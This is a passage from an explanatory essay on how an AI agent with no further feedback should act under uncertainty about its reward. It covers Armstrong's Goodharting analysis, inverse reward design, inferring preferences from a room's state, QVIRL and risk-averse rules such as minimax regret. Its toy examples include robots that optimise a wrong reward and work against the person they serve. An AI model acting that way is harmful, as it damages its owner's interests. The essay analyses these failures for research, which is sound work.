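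Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to normalise across all the decisions an agent might face, which lets some decisions matter more to one theory than to another. They show that normalising each decision separately can produce cycles, in which the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. But a single scale for all decisions requires a probability distribution over every option the agent might ever have, and there is no obvious way to choose one. Gustafsson also argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation under every theory the person considers possible.

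Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also consider an objection to equal say. Theories cannot be treated unfairly in the way people can, so a theory that implies more is at stake should perhaps have more influence. The objection is strong for an agent that serves one person. If the rug weight of −3 reflects how much the person minds, rescaling it discards that information. Normalising makes more sense when the units are arbitrary, or when an improbable candidate with enormous numbers would otherwise determine every choice. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) describes how this second problem carries over from ordinary expected-value reasoning to moral uncertainty.

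### Staking everything on the likelier reward

Even when candidate reward functions share units, an expected-value agent can optimise one and ignore another that is almost as likely. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that this behaviour can be exactly right, though many people would see it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it hard.

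Armstrong's robot moves along a row of three squares. Under one candidate reward it earns 1 for every turn on the left square, and under the other, 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns the left-hand reward a probability of 50.1% and the right-hand reward 49.9%. The best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which earns nothing under the right-hand reward even though that reward is only 0.2 percentage points less likely.

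Armstrong defends maximising the likelier reward by imagining an agent that wants only the right-hand reward. The agent knows that a robot will be unsure between that reward and one other, and can't collect both at once. As far as the agent knows, the robot is equally likely to consider either one more probable. The agent should want the robot to maximise whichever reward it considers more probable. Over the 100 turns after the robot reaches a side square, that policy gives each reward an even chance of totalling 100, so each averages 50. If the robot divided its time between the squares, it would lose at least one turn in the middle, and each reward would average at most 49.5.

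An agent that wants the left-hand reward should give the same answer, so both agents accept the policy before they know which reward is more likely. Once they know, the agent whose reward is less likely would want a different policy. Beforehand, choosing the less likely reward or picking one by coin toss looks just as good to both. The advantage over sharing is small and comes entirely from the turn that the robot loses in the middle when it shares.

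Armstrong then lists four conditions under which people shouldn't unduly fear that an agent will optimise the wrong thing:

- The agent maximises the probability-weighted mixture of rewards, not just the most likely one.
- The candidates include an ideal reward, and the prior doesn't penalise it.
- The candidates are normalised.
- If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the agent's model includes them.

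In the three-square example, maximising the mixture and maximising the most likely reward lead to the same behaviour, because every turn spent earning one reward is a turn not spent earning the other. The desk-tidying robot, however, would tidy if it maximised its most likely reward but leave the papers alone if it maximised the mixture.

The second condition fails if the prior favours simple reward functions and what people want is complicated. The agreement beforehand then no longer holds, because the true reward no longer has an even chance of being the favoured one. In the extreme case, the prior leaves out the true reward.

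Armstrong includes normalisation because some rewards are easier to increase than others. Suppose an agent can use each hour to gain either 100 units of a candidate reward that has a 5% probability of being correct, or 1 unit of a candidate that has a 95% probability. The expected gains are 5 and 0.95, so the agent works only on the unlikely candidate. An agent that considers thousands of candidates will probably find a few that are easy to satisfy and not too improbable. Armstrong writes that normalising removes this problem entirely and introduces only small distortions, but the trolley and coffee examples suggest that the distortions can be large enough to reverse a decision.

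### Diminishing returns and the Pareto boundary

The fourth condition changes behaviour most visibly. Suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between two goals, and the person wants only one of them. The person wants the first goal with probability p, and the agent gives that goal a share x of its effort. If returns are linear, the expected reward is px + (1 − p)(1 − x), so the agent sets x to 1 whenever p is above one half.

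Now let each goal's reward be the square root of the effort it receives, so that the first hour helps more than the tenth. The agent maximises

p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x).

At the best division, moving a little effort from one goal to the other gains nothing, so p/√x = (1 − p)/√(1 − x). Solving this gives

x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

At p = 0.6, the first goal receives 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the effort, whereas under a linear reward it would receive all of it. At p = 0.501, the agent divides its effort almost equally. The agent is still maximising the mean reward and has no aversion to risk. It splits its effort because the first bit of effort on a neglected goal adds so much reward.

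Improbable goals still receive very little effort. A goal with a probability of 1% gets about one ten-thousandth of the total, which yields about 1% of that goal's maximum reward. If the reward is the logarithm of effort, a goal's share equals its probability, because the penalty for giving any goal no effort is infinite.

Armstrong uses a much milder form of diminishing returns, in which a square that the robot has already occupied for n turns gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1) on the next turn. For any discount factor below 1, and any probabilities above zero, the best policy then visits both squares infinitely often, but the first switch can take a very long time. If the left-hand reward has a probability of 0.9 and the logarithm is natural, the robot has no reason to visit the right-hand square until it has spent about 3,000 turns on the left. At a probability of 0.99, this rises to more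 than 10⁴² turns.

The Pareto boundary shows more generally when an agent will share. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its return under one candidate on the horizontal axis and its return under the other on the vertical axis. The boundary consists of the policies whose return under one candidate can't be raised without lowering their return under the other. In the effort example with linear returns, the boundary is a straight line between the two extremes. The agent chooses one extreme if its belief in the first candidate is above 50% and the other if it is below, so a small error in a prior near 50% can move the agent from one extreme to the other.

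With square-root returns, the boundary is a quarter of a circle. The best point moves smoothly along this curve as the probabilities change, so a small error in the prior moves it only slightly. At p = 0.6, the first goal gets 83% of its maximum reward and the second gets 55%. The agent moves to either end only when it is nearly certain which goal is right. Real boundaries may have both straight and curved stretches, so an agent could be insensitive to its prior in one region and switch abruptly in another.

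The available actions also affect the boundary. Armstrong adds a square that gives 0.7 under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and another square with these values reversed. With the original probabilities, the first averages about 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 on the plain left square. The robot moves there and earns something under either reward, even though both are linear. In another version, one square gives 1.5 under the left-hand reward and −0.1 under the right-hand one, and another has the reverse values. The first averages about 0.70 per turn, so the robot stays there and actively harms the person if the right-hand reward is the true one. Armstrong expects this kind of conflict when the candidate rewards are antagonistic, for example if one is for keeping people happy and the other is only for minimising suffering.

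### A blue door and a red window

*If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (Armstrong, 2020) applies this reasoning to an agent that has learned to run through mazes to a red door. In training, the door was the only red object, and each run ended when the agent reached it. The agent then enters a maze with a blue door and a red window but no red door.

The reward might be for reaching a red door, any door or any red object. It might also be for every turn spent next to one of these, since the training runs ended before the agent could tell reaching from staying. Of these six candidates, the two that involve a red door make no difference here because this maze has no red doors.

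If the run doesn't end at the first object, the agent should visit both the door and the window. The order depends on how likely each is to be the goal and on the layout of the maze. Suppose the door is four moves away, the window is six moves away, and they are eight moves apart. With γ = 0.9, and counting only the rewards for reaching an object, the agent should go to the door first unless the window is more than 1.7 times as likely to be the goal.

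After visiting both the door and the window, the agent has collected any reward for reaching them. Only rewards for staying beside an object remain, so it should stand forever beside whichever object is more likely to be the right one. The same uncertainty about doors and red objects therefore leads the agent first to visit both and then to stay with one. This is because the reward for reaching an object diminishes as sharply as possible, falling to zero after the first time, while the reward for staying is the same every turn. If the rewards for staying also diminished, the agent might walk back and forth between the two objects.

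The modeller has to specify the right kind of diminishing returns. A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 analysis worried that an agent unsure how fast returns diminish would favour the candidate rewards whose returns diminish slowly. The worry is justified, since 100 hours of effort are worth 100 under a linear reward but only 10 under a square root. Someone replied with a recommendation to normalise these candidates too, but that brings back the problem of choosing a scale.

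Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) extends the modelling by sorting the things a person might care about into different kinds. Some add value roughly in proportion to their amount. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and everything else loses its value without them. A third kind, such as suffering, becomes disastrous past some point. Suppose the agent knows that three of ten things are necessary, but not which three. If it lets one of the ten fail while the other nine are intact and nothing disastrous has happened, it loses three-tenths of the expected value, which is usually enough to make it protect all ten.

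Getting the number slightly wrong does little damage, since the agent would still lose a substantial fraction by sacrificing any necessary good. Classifying a necessary good as an ordinary one is far worse, because the agent may trade it away completely for more of something else. Omitting a variable has the same effect. Armstrong's method therefore tolerates rough probabilities, but the designers still need to know what kinds of things people value.

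### One person bears the loss

AI safety researcher Abram Demski doubts that a mixture of imperfect rewards is much safer than a single imperfect reward. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski points out that a candidate reward's probability sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee that the agent's choices will do well under it. Suppose the true reward has a probability of 40%, and some plan is worth −100 under it and +70 under every other candidate. The plan's expected value is −40 + 42 = 2, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. Demski argues that, without further assumptions, the true reward is guaranteed some consideration only if its probability is above one half.

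Armstrong replied that this is correct only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If a person loses a great deal when some key resource runs out, the agent will protect that resource even if the reward that values it is less probable. Demski agreed that more assumptions would help, but preferred to look at how the candidate rewards overlap. Rewards that all fit the same evidence should agree about many things, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while ruining one.

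Demski's objection also exposes a weakness in the idea that the agents would agree beforehand. Armstrong's imagined agents accept the gamble because they don't know which reward the robot will favour. A person who wants the robot on the right-hand square doesn't have that uncertainty. There is only one person, with one true reward, and if the robot goes left, that person gets nothing and no one else gains.

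Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, argues that when risk is involved, it can matter whether designers consider one agent's choice or the combined effect of many such choices. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million of these robots, and 60% of buyers want the left-hand square. Sending every robot left gives 600,000 buyers everything they want and 400,000 nothing. Dividing each robot's time equally would give every buyer half, equivalent to 500,000 full successes even with no loss from crossing the middle. For the manufacturer, going left is reliably better by at least 100,000 full successes, but each buyer still faces a 40% chance of owning a useless robot.

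A single owner can get some of the same averaging if the robot makes many decisions about unrelated matters. If it makes 100 equally important choices, and each has an independent 60% chance of suiting the owner, the number that turn out well will usually be close to 60, so the owner has good reason to accept the policy in advance. But if all 100 choices depend on the same unknown weight, as in the paperclip and staple factory, repetition doesn't help, and whether to accept the gamble depends on the owner's attitude to risk.

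Philosophers disagree about whose attitude to risk should count when one person chooses for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Buchak holds that the chooser should use the affected person's own attitude, if it is known, while Bovens thinks the chooser may reasonably be more cautious than that person. Neither view automatically supports gambling all of the robot's effort on the likelier goal. Suppose the owner would rather have half of the robot's effort for certain than a 60% chance of all of it. A linear reward contradicts this preference because it values the gamble at 0.6 and the equal split at 0.5. The square-root reward fits it, valuing the gamble at 0.6 and the equal split at 0.71. Under the square-root reward, the robot would do better still by giving 69% of its effort to the likelier goal.

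The designers can make that correction only if they know how the owner feels about such gambles, and they can't learn this from choices between guaranteed outcomes. Someone who always prefers more of the robot's time to less would make the same choices between guaranteed amounts whether they valued that time linearly or by its square root.

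## Where the prior comes from when nobody can be asked

An agent that will get no more feedback can still start from evidence that people produced earlier. Its designers wrote down a reward function, the people it serves arranged the place where it works, and someone may have recorded them doing the task themselves. Jeon and colleagues fit all three kinds of evidence into one model. They treat the evidence as an option c that a person picked from a set of options, and they link every option to the behaviour ξ that goes with it:

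P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × E[r(ξ) | c])

This is the Boltzmann model that the coffee robot used to interpret a person's detour, where the options were routes. For a written reward, the options are all the rewards the designer could have written, each linked to the behaviour it would produce. For the state of a room, they are all the states the room could be in, each linked to the histories that end in that state. The robot usually has to guess what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make it infer the wrong reward.

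### The reward a designer wrote

Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, rests on an assumption about designers. They have a particular training environment in mind, and they are more likely to write a proxy reward if it produces good behaviour there, as judged by the true reward. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the proxy's weights, w* is the true weights, and M̃ is the training environment. The vector φ̃ lists the average feature values of the robot's behaviour when it follows the proxy in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

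P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer might have written. Without it, a candidate that gives high reward to all behaviour would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

Suppose the training map contains a lawn. The straight route takes four moves and crosses three squares of grass, while the detour takes six moves and crosses none. Each move earns a reward of −1, the true weight on grass is either 0 or −2, and the designer writes down one of these two numbers as a proxy. The robot crosses the lawn if the proxy is 0 and takes the detour if it is −2. If β is 1, a designer whose true weight is −2 writes −2 with probability 0.98, and a designer whose true weight is 0 writes −2 with probability 0.12. A robot that starts with even odds and receives a proxy of −2 then assigns probability 0.89 to the true weight being −2.

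Suppose the true reward also has a weight on lava, which is either 0 or −100. The training map has no lava, so every route has a lava count of zero, and the lava weight drops out of both w*·φ̃ and Z. The proxy is therefore equally likely under both values, even if it lists lava with a weight of 0. The robot's belief about lava stays the same as its prior unless the prior links the lava weight to the grass weight. If people who dislike grass also tend to dislike lava, learning about the grass shifts the belief about lava too.

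The posterior has a similar gap when two features always occur together in training. If two sensors both detect the target and always give the same reading, we can infer their total weight from the proxy, but not how to divide it between them.

Z is hard to compute because the robot has to plan its behaviour under every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over only a random sample of proxies, plus the candidate being evaluated. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all trajectories in the training environment, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as β identical demonstrations by a person, and infers the reward from them. A larger β represents more trust in the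 designer.

With either approximation, the robot still has no evidence about lava, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues paired this posterior with a risk-averse rule.

### An unbroken vase

The state of a room can reveal wishes that nobody thought to write down. In the main example of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact, although Alice has been moving around the room for some time. Relatively few of the paths she could have taken would have left it unbroken, so she probably took care not to break it.

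Suppose a careless person has a 10% chance of breaking the vase each time they cross the room, and a careful person has a 1% chance. After 20 crossings, the vase survives with probability 0.12 if the person is careless and 0.82 if the person is careful. A robot that started at 50% and found the vase intact would be 87% sure that the person cares about it. After five crossings, it would be 62% sure.

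The algorithm that Shah and colleagues built, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to whole histories. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps, usually choosing better actions over worse ones, and adds up the probability of every history that ends in the observed state s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

It then adjusts θ, starting from a Gaussian prior, to find the most probable reward parameters, which gives a single estimate, not a distribution. The researchers also wrote a version that samples from the full posterior, which an agent without feedback would need, but they found it relatively noisy and slow. Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to the task reward Alice specified.

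Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others in small grid worlds. One followed the task reward literally, one incurred a penalty for changing any feature of the starting state, and one incurred a penalty for making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
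| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task reward includes the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

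The robot penalized for any change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple test, the robot that learned from the state saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. In the battery tests, it saw that one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. It concluded both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the evidence fit both wishes almost equally well.

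In the last test, the robot knew where Alice had started, and no sensible route from there went near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke it. When the researchers replaced this knowledge with a uniform prior over Alice's starting point, the robot spared the vase, because it now considered histories in which Alice would have had to walk around the vase.

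The robot also has to assume a value for T, the number of actions Alice has taken. If it assumes only one or two, it remains quite uncertain about what Alice wants. If it assumes too many, such as 100, it still correctly infers what to avoid, but it underestimates Alice's interest in apples, because someone keen on apples would have picked far more than two in that time.

These experiments gave the robot a complete model of its environment and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with learned features and trained models to simulate human actions backwards in time. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, the algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state sampled from an expert policy. This is a large advance on grid worlds, though a single state probably reveals more about an expert's skill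 than the state of a living room reveals about everything its owner values.

People value some things that they did nothing to produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action. A robot that looks only for signs of human effort would not infer that people want to keep the oxygen.

### Large changes to a world people have arranged

A broader argument also applies to the oxygen. Natural selection adapted people to life on this planet, and they have since spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves. The present world is far better for humans than a random arrangement of matter, so a large or random change will probably make it worse. If people could have foreseen and reached a very different state that was better, they would probably have done so already.

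This suggests that the prior for unfamiliar states should have a low mean and a heavy lower tail. It should allow a small chance that such a state is wonderful, a much larger chance that it is bad, and some chance of disasters as severe as human extinction.

As with the papers on the owner's desk, a small chance of a large negative weight lowers the mean, so an agent that maximizes expected reward becomes cautious without a risk-averse rule. If unfamiliar terrain is harmless with probability 0.95 and has a weight of −100 with probability 0.05, its mean weight is −5, and the robot goes around a square of lava even if crossing it would save four moves.

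The argument is weaker where an agent can do things that people never could. A new vaccine takes the world into a state nobody has observed, and people are glad of it. Designers also have to decide what counts as a large change, since moving a comma in a contract may matter more than repainting a house. They also have to choose how heavy the tail should be without evidence, because the agent has no observations of these states. If they make it too heavy, the agent will do nothing.

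### What demonstrations leave open

Recordings of people doing the task give the agent more evidence, but many reward functions can explain the same recording. A person who carries coffee around the rug could have any rug weight below about −0.67, the point at which the detour becomes the better route. With β at 0.5, weights of −10 and −100 both predict the detour with a probability above 0.99999, so the robot could not tell them apart even from a hundred recorded detours. But if it later has to choose between stepping on one square of rug and breaking a lamp with a weight of −50, it should step on the rug if the rug weight is −10 and break the lamp if it is −100. Its choice will therefore depend on how much probability the prior gives to each weight.

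An agent that has to act on a mean therefore needs a whole posterior, which until recently researchers could compute only for small problems. The usual methods try many reward functions and have to solve a new planning problem for each. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working backwards from Q-values. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

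Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value. The network also outputs a code that determines how strongly this Q-value is correlated with others. The reward then follows in one step, as the value of acting now minus the discounted value of what comes next:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Since the Q-values are uncertain, so is the reward. QVIRL describes the Q-values with normal distributions. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so the method approximates it with a normal distribution, comparing the actions two at a time. Training makes the demonstrated actions likely under the Boltzmann model while keeping the implied rewards close to the designers' prior.

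Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, compared with 52.1% for AVRIL, a similar earlier method. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no Bayesian method of this kind had done. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that produces only a single estimate.

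The grid-world result shows that QVIRL computes the posterior accurately when its model of the demonstrator is right. The simulated experts made only the random mistakes that the Boltzmann model describes, whereas people also make systematic ones.

### Separating values from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot cannot learn both a person's wishes and their mistakes from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's biases.

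For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A person who always walks around the rug may want it clean and plan well, or may want it dirty and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help tell them apart.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit:

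- a planner that produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does

Any sensible pair (p, R) of planner and reward has an opposite, (−p, −R), in which the person's wishes are reversed and the planner reverses them again. The opposite pair takes only slightly longer to describe. If a prior gave the two equal weight, R and −R would cancel in the mean reward, and an expected-value agent would have no reason to prefer any action. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the agent follows, there is a possible reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

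They conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how much each bias distorts each decision. In one experiment they cite, thinking about irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone presents the question differently.

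Critics of this conjecture reply that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have to compute it from the person's real goals and reasoning, since these produced the behaviour. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the absurd pairs, which have π built into them, would be slightly longer. Showing that the sensible pair is complex doesn't answer this objection, because π may be just as complex. The counterargument is that the sensible pair also specifies which actions are mistakes, which π does not. This information adds length unless some short recipe can extract the mistakes from the behaviour, and nobody has found such a recipe.

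The opposite pair remains a problem even if the critics are right. A standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit of program, so an opposite pair that is ten bits longer would be about 1,000 times less likely. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and it would be reckless to let a robot's belief about whether people enjoy or hate being hurt depend on that choice.

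Another objection is that the same reasoning would discredit Occam's razor in physics, but the two cases differ in their consequences. A physicist who adds a pointless double negation to the laws of nature still predicts every experiment correctly. An agent that attributes reversed wishes to a person also predicts that person's behavior correctly, but then works against them.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is a crude example, since it assumes that people seldom make serious mistakes. The designers of an agent that will get no feedback have to build such assumptions into its prior, because nobody will be able to correct the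 agent when it misreads a person.

### A prior that leaves out the true reward

Under Bayes' rule, a candidate that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. The posterior then concentrates on whichever of the remaining candidates explains the evidence best, even if all of them are wrong.

Suppose the coffee robot still considers only two rug weights, 0 and −3, but the person is walking around the rug because a baby is asleep beside it. The robot has no feature for sleeping babies. After it has seen ten detours, the odds that the person minds about the rug have risen from 3:7 to about 160,000:1. If the parents then move the cot next to the detour, the robot will carry its coffee past the baby. The added evidence has made the robot more confident in an explanation that is still wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise warn that a wrong model of a person's reward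 can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

A prior can also exclude the true reward because the features have the wrong form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their method would probably fail if it described terrain by its red, green and blue values. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green, and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. A weighted sum that penalises red and green must penalise yellow by the total of both, so no set of weights can penalise lava and grass while rewarding the target.

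If more feedback is coming, giving a candidate reward function a probability of one in a million is far better than giving it zero, because enough evidence can still raise that probability. Once feedback has ended, the difference nearly disappears, because the candidate contributes only a millionth of its reward to the mean and affects the agent's choice only if the stakes are enormous. Designers can reserve some probability for features they forgot, but they then have to choose a mean weight for those features. The argument about large changes is a reason to make that weight negative.

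### Recovering from a bad prior

Even a prior that includes the true reward may take a lot of evidence to correct. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, using a system that learns from facial expressions. Participants watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings. A neural network learned to estimate from their faces which of the three events had just happened.

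The researchers then tested whether the system could work out the correct ranking of the three events out of six possible rankings. They started it from six priors, including some that put most of the probability on a wrong ranking, and updated each one with reactions drawn at random from recordings kept out of training. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. With enough data, the system recovered the true ranking from four of the six priors.

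The hardest prior to overcome put a probability of 0.9 on the second-best ranking, which correctly places the passenger first but swaps the roadblock and the parked car. It was harder to overcome than any prior favouring the exact reverse of the true ranking, probably because participants reacted similarly to the two kinds of crash, so each reaction gave little evidence for one ranking over the other.

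The other five rankings shared the remaining 0.1 equally, so the ranking the designers favoured began 45 times as likely as the true one. If each reaction favoured the true ranking by a factor of 1.5, ten reactions would overturn those odds. If the factor were only 1.05, it would take 79, so an agent whose feedback stopped after 30 would still be acting on its designers' mistake.

Cui and colleagues recommend starting from a uniform prior unless there is a good reason to prefer another. This is sound advice for six rankings, one of which must be correct. It is harder to apply to a weight such as lava's, because a uniform prior needs a lower and an upper limit, and the agent acts on the mean, which is the midpoint between them.

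## Cautious rules that penalise uncertainty about the reward

Designers who want a robot to avoid lava can give lava a negative mean weight in the prior, but then they must decide in advance that lava is probably bad. They can also keep the prior and change the decision rule, so that the agent penalises any plan whose return depends heavily on which candidate reward is true. Several such risk-averse rules exist, and their choices can differ from one another as much as they differ from those of the expected-value rule.

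### Five rules in one garden

Suppose a gardening robot is working while its owner is out of reach. Some unfamiliar plants have come up in a flower bed. The robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner treasures them, a 70% chance that he or she doesn't care, and a 20% chance that he or she hates them. It has time for one job, and the rewards are as follows.

| Job | Treasures them (10%) | Doesn't care (70%) | Hates them (20%) |
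|---|---|---|---|
| Dig them up | −15 | 9 | 13 |
| Cut them back | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Move them to pots | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Cover them with a cloth | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mow the lawn instead | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the five rules picks a different job, shown in bold.

| Job | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus one standard deviation | Average of the worst 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig them up | **7.4** | −15 | −0.2 | −3 | 18 |
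| Cut them back | 6.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 3 | **3** |
| Move them to pots | 6.1 | 2 | 3.0 | **3.5** | 4 |
| Cover them with a cloth | 4.6 | 1 | **3.4** | 3 | 8 |
| Mow the lawn instead | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 | 10 |

A worst-case robot compares the jobs by the lowest reward each could earn, so it mows the lawn. It would do the same if the chance that the owner treasures the plants were one in a million, because the rule ignores probabilities. With a continuous prior, the robot usually draws a sample of weights and plans for the worst of those. Its choice then depends on the probabilities, but also on which weights it happens to draw. If the gardening robot drew ten owners at random, it would have a 35% chance of drawing none who treasures the plants, in which case it would dig them up.

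Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation takes account of the whole distribution, but it penalises outcomes that are better than expected as well as those that are worse. Under this rule, the robot covers the plants with a cloth, even though moving them to pots is at least as good for every possible owner. Pots score lower only because an owner who hates the plants would be much happier with pots than with the cloth, which raises the standard deviation from 1.2 to 3.1.

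Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst few per cent of cases. One or five per cent is typical, but the table uses 20% so that the average includes more than one kind of owner. For the pots, the owner treasures the plants in half of the worst 20% of cases and doesn't care in the other half, so CVaR is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. A related measure, value at risk, is the return at the edge of the worst 20%. For digging, it is 9, and it would still be 9 if digging up treasured plants carried a penalty of 1,000, because the owner treasures them in only 10% of cases.

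The last column shows the most that each job could lose compared with the best job for the same owner. A robot that follows the minimax regret rule picks the job with the smallest figure. Here it cuts the plants back, and no owner loses more than 3. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies this rule to MDPs in which the designers can only put bounds on each reward. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whatever the true reward. Worst-case planning gives a much weaker guarantee, since an owner who hates the plants would lose 10 in this example.

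Regan and Boutilier compared minimax regret with worst-case planning on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, while a simulated user answered questions about the rewards. The minimax regret policies did better by a wide margin under the true reward. They are harder to compute because they are planned against an adversary who picks one reward function and keeps it for the whole task, whereas worst-case planning needs only two linear programs.

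Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, and it depends on which options are available. If the robot has no spade to dig with, the best possible reward from an owner who doesn't care falls from 9 to 6. The largest regret for potting the plants is then 1, so the robot pots them instead of cutting them back, even though it would not have chosen to dig anyway.

### Correlation between weights

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard deviation is easy to calculate. Let μ be the mean of the weights and Σ their covariance matrix, which contains each weight's variance and shows how each pair of weights varies together. A plan with feature totals φ has a mean return of μ·φ and a variance of

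Var(w·φ) = φᵀΣφ,

which is the sum of φᵢφⱼ × Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all i and j.

Correlations between weights don't affect a plan's mean return, so an expected-value agent can ignore them, but a cautious agent can't because they change the variance. Suppose two weights each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, their correlation is ρ, and a plan has φ = (1, 1). Its mean return is 2 and its variance is 1 + 1 + 2ρ = 2(1 + ρ). If the agent subtracts one standard deviation, the plan scores 0.10 when ρ is 0.8, 0.59 when ρ is zero, and 1.37 when ρ is −0.8. An agent with a safe alternative worth 0.5 would reject the plan in the first case and accept it in the other two. Designers who write a separate prior for each weight are assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that ρ is zero.

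Evidence can also create correlations between weights. If a robot knows only the total weight of two sensors that always gave the same reading in training, any increase in one weight means an equal decrease in the other, so ρ is close to −1. The variance is then near zero for a square that both sensors identify as the target, where φ = (1, 1), but 1 for a square that only one sensor identifies as the target, where φ = (1, 0). A cautious robot therefore prefers the square that both sensors identify, while an expected-value robot may go to whichever square is closer.

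As with the paperclips and staples, repetition doesn't average out the risk, because all squares of the same unknown terrain share one weight. The total reward for crossing 100 of them has 100 times the standard deviation of the reward for crossing one, compared with ten times if the squares had independent weights.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in a grid world they called Lavaland. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with a target to reach. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. One robot maximised the designer's proxy reward literally. The others treated the proxy as evidence about the true reward weights, sampled weights from the resulting posterior, and planned for the worst sample. The researchers counted the runs in which a robot entered lava.

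In the two easier versions, the robot had a ready-made feature for each terrain. One version added lava, a feature that never appeared in training. The other used two sets of sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava, which one set registered as the target and the other as grass. The cautious robots reliably avoided the lava in both versions, while the literal robot often drove into it.

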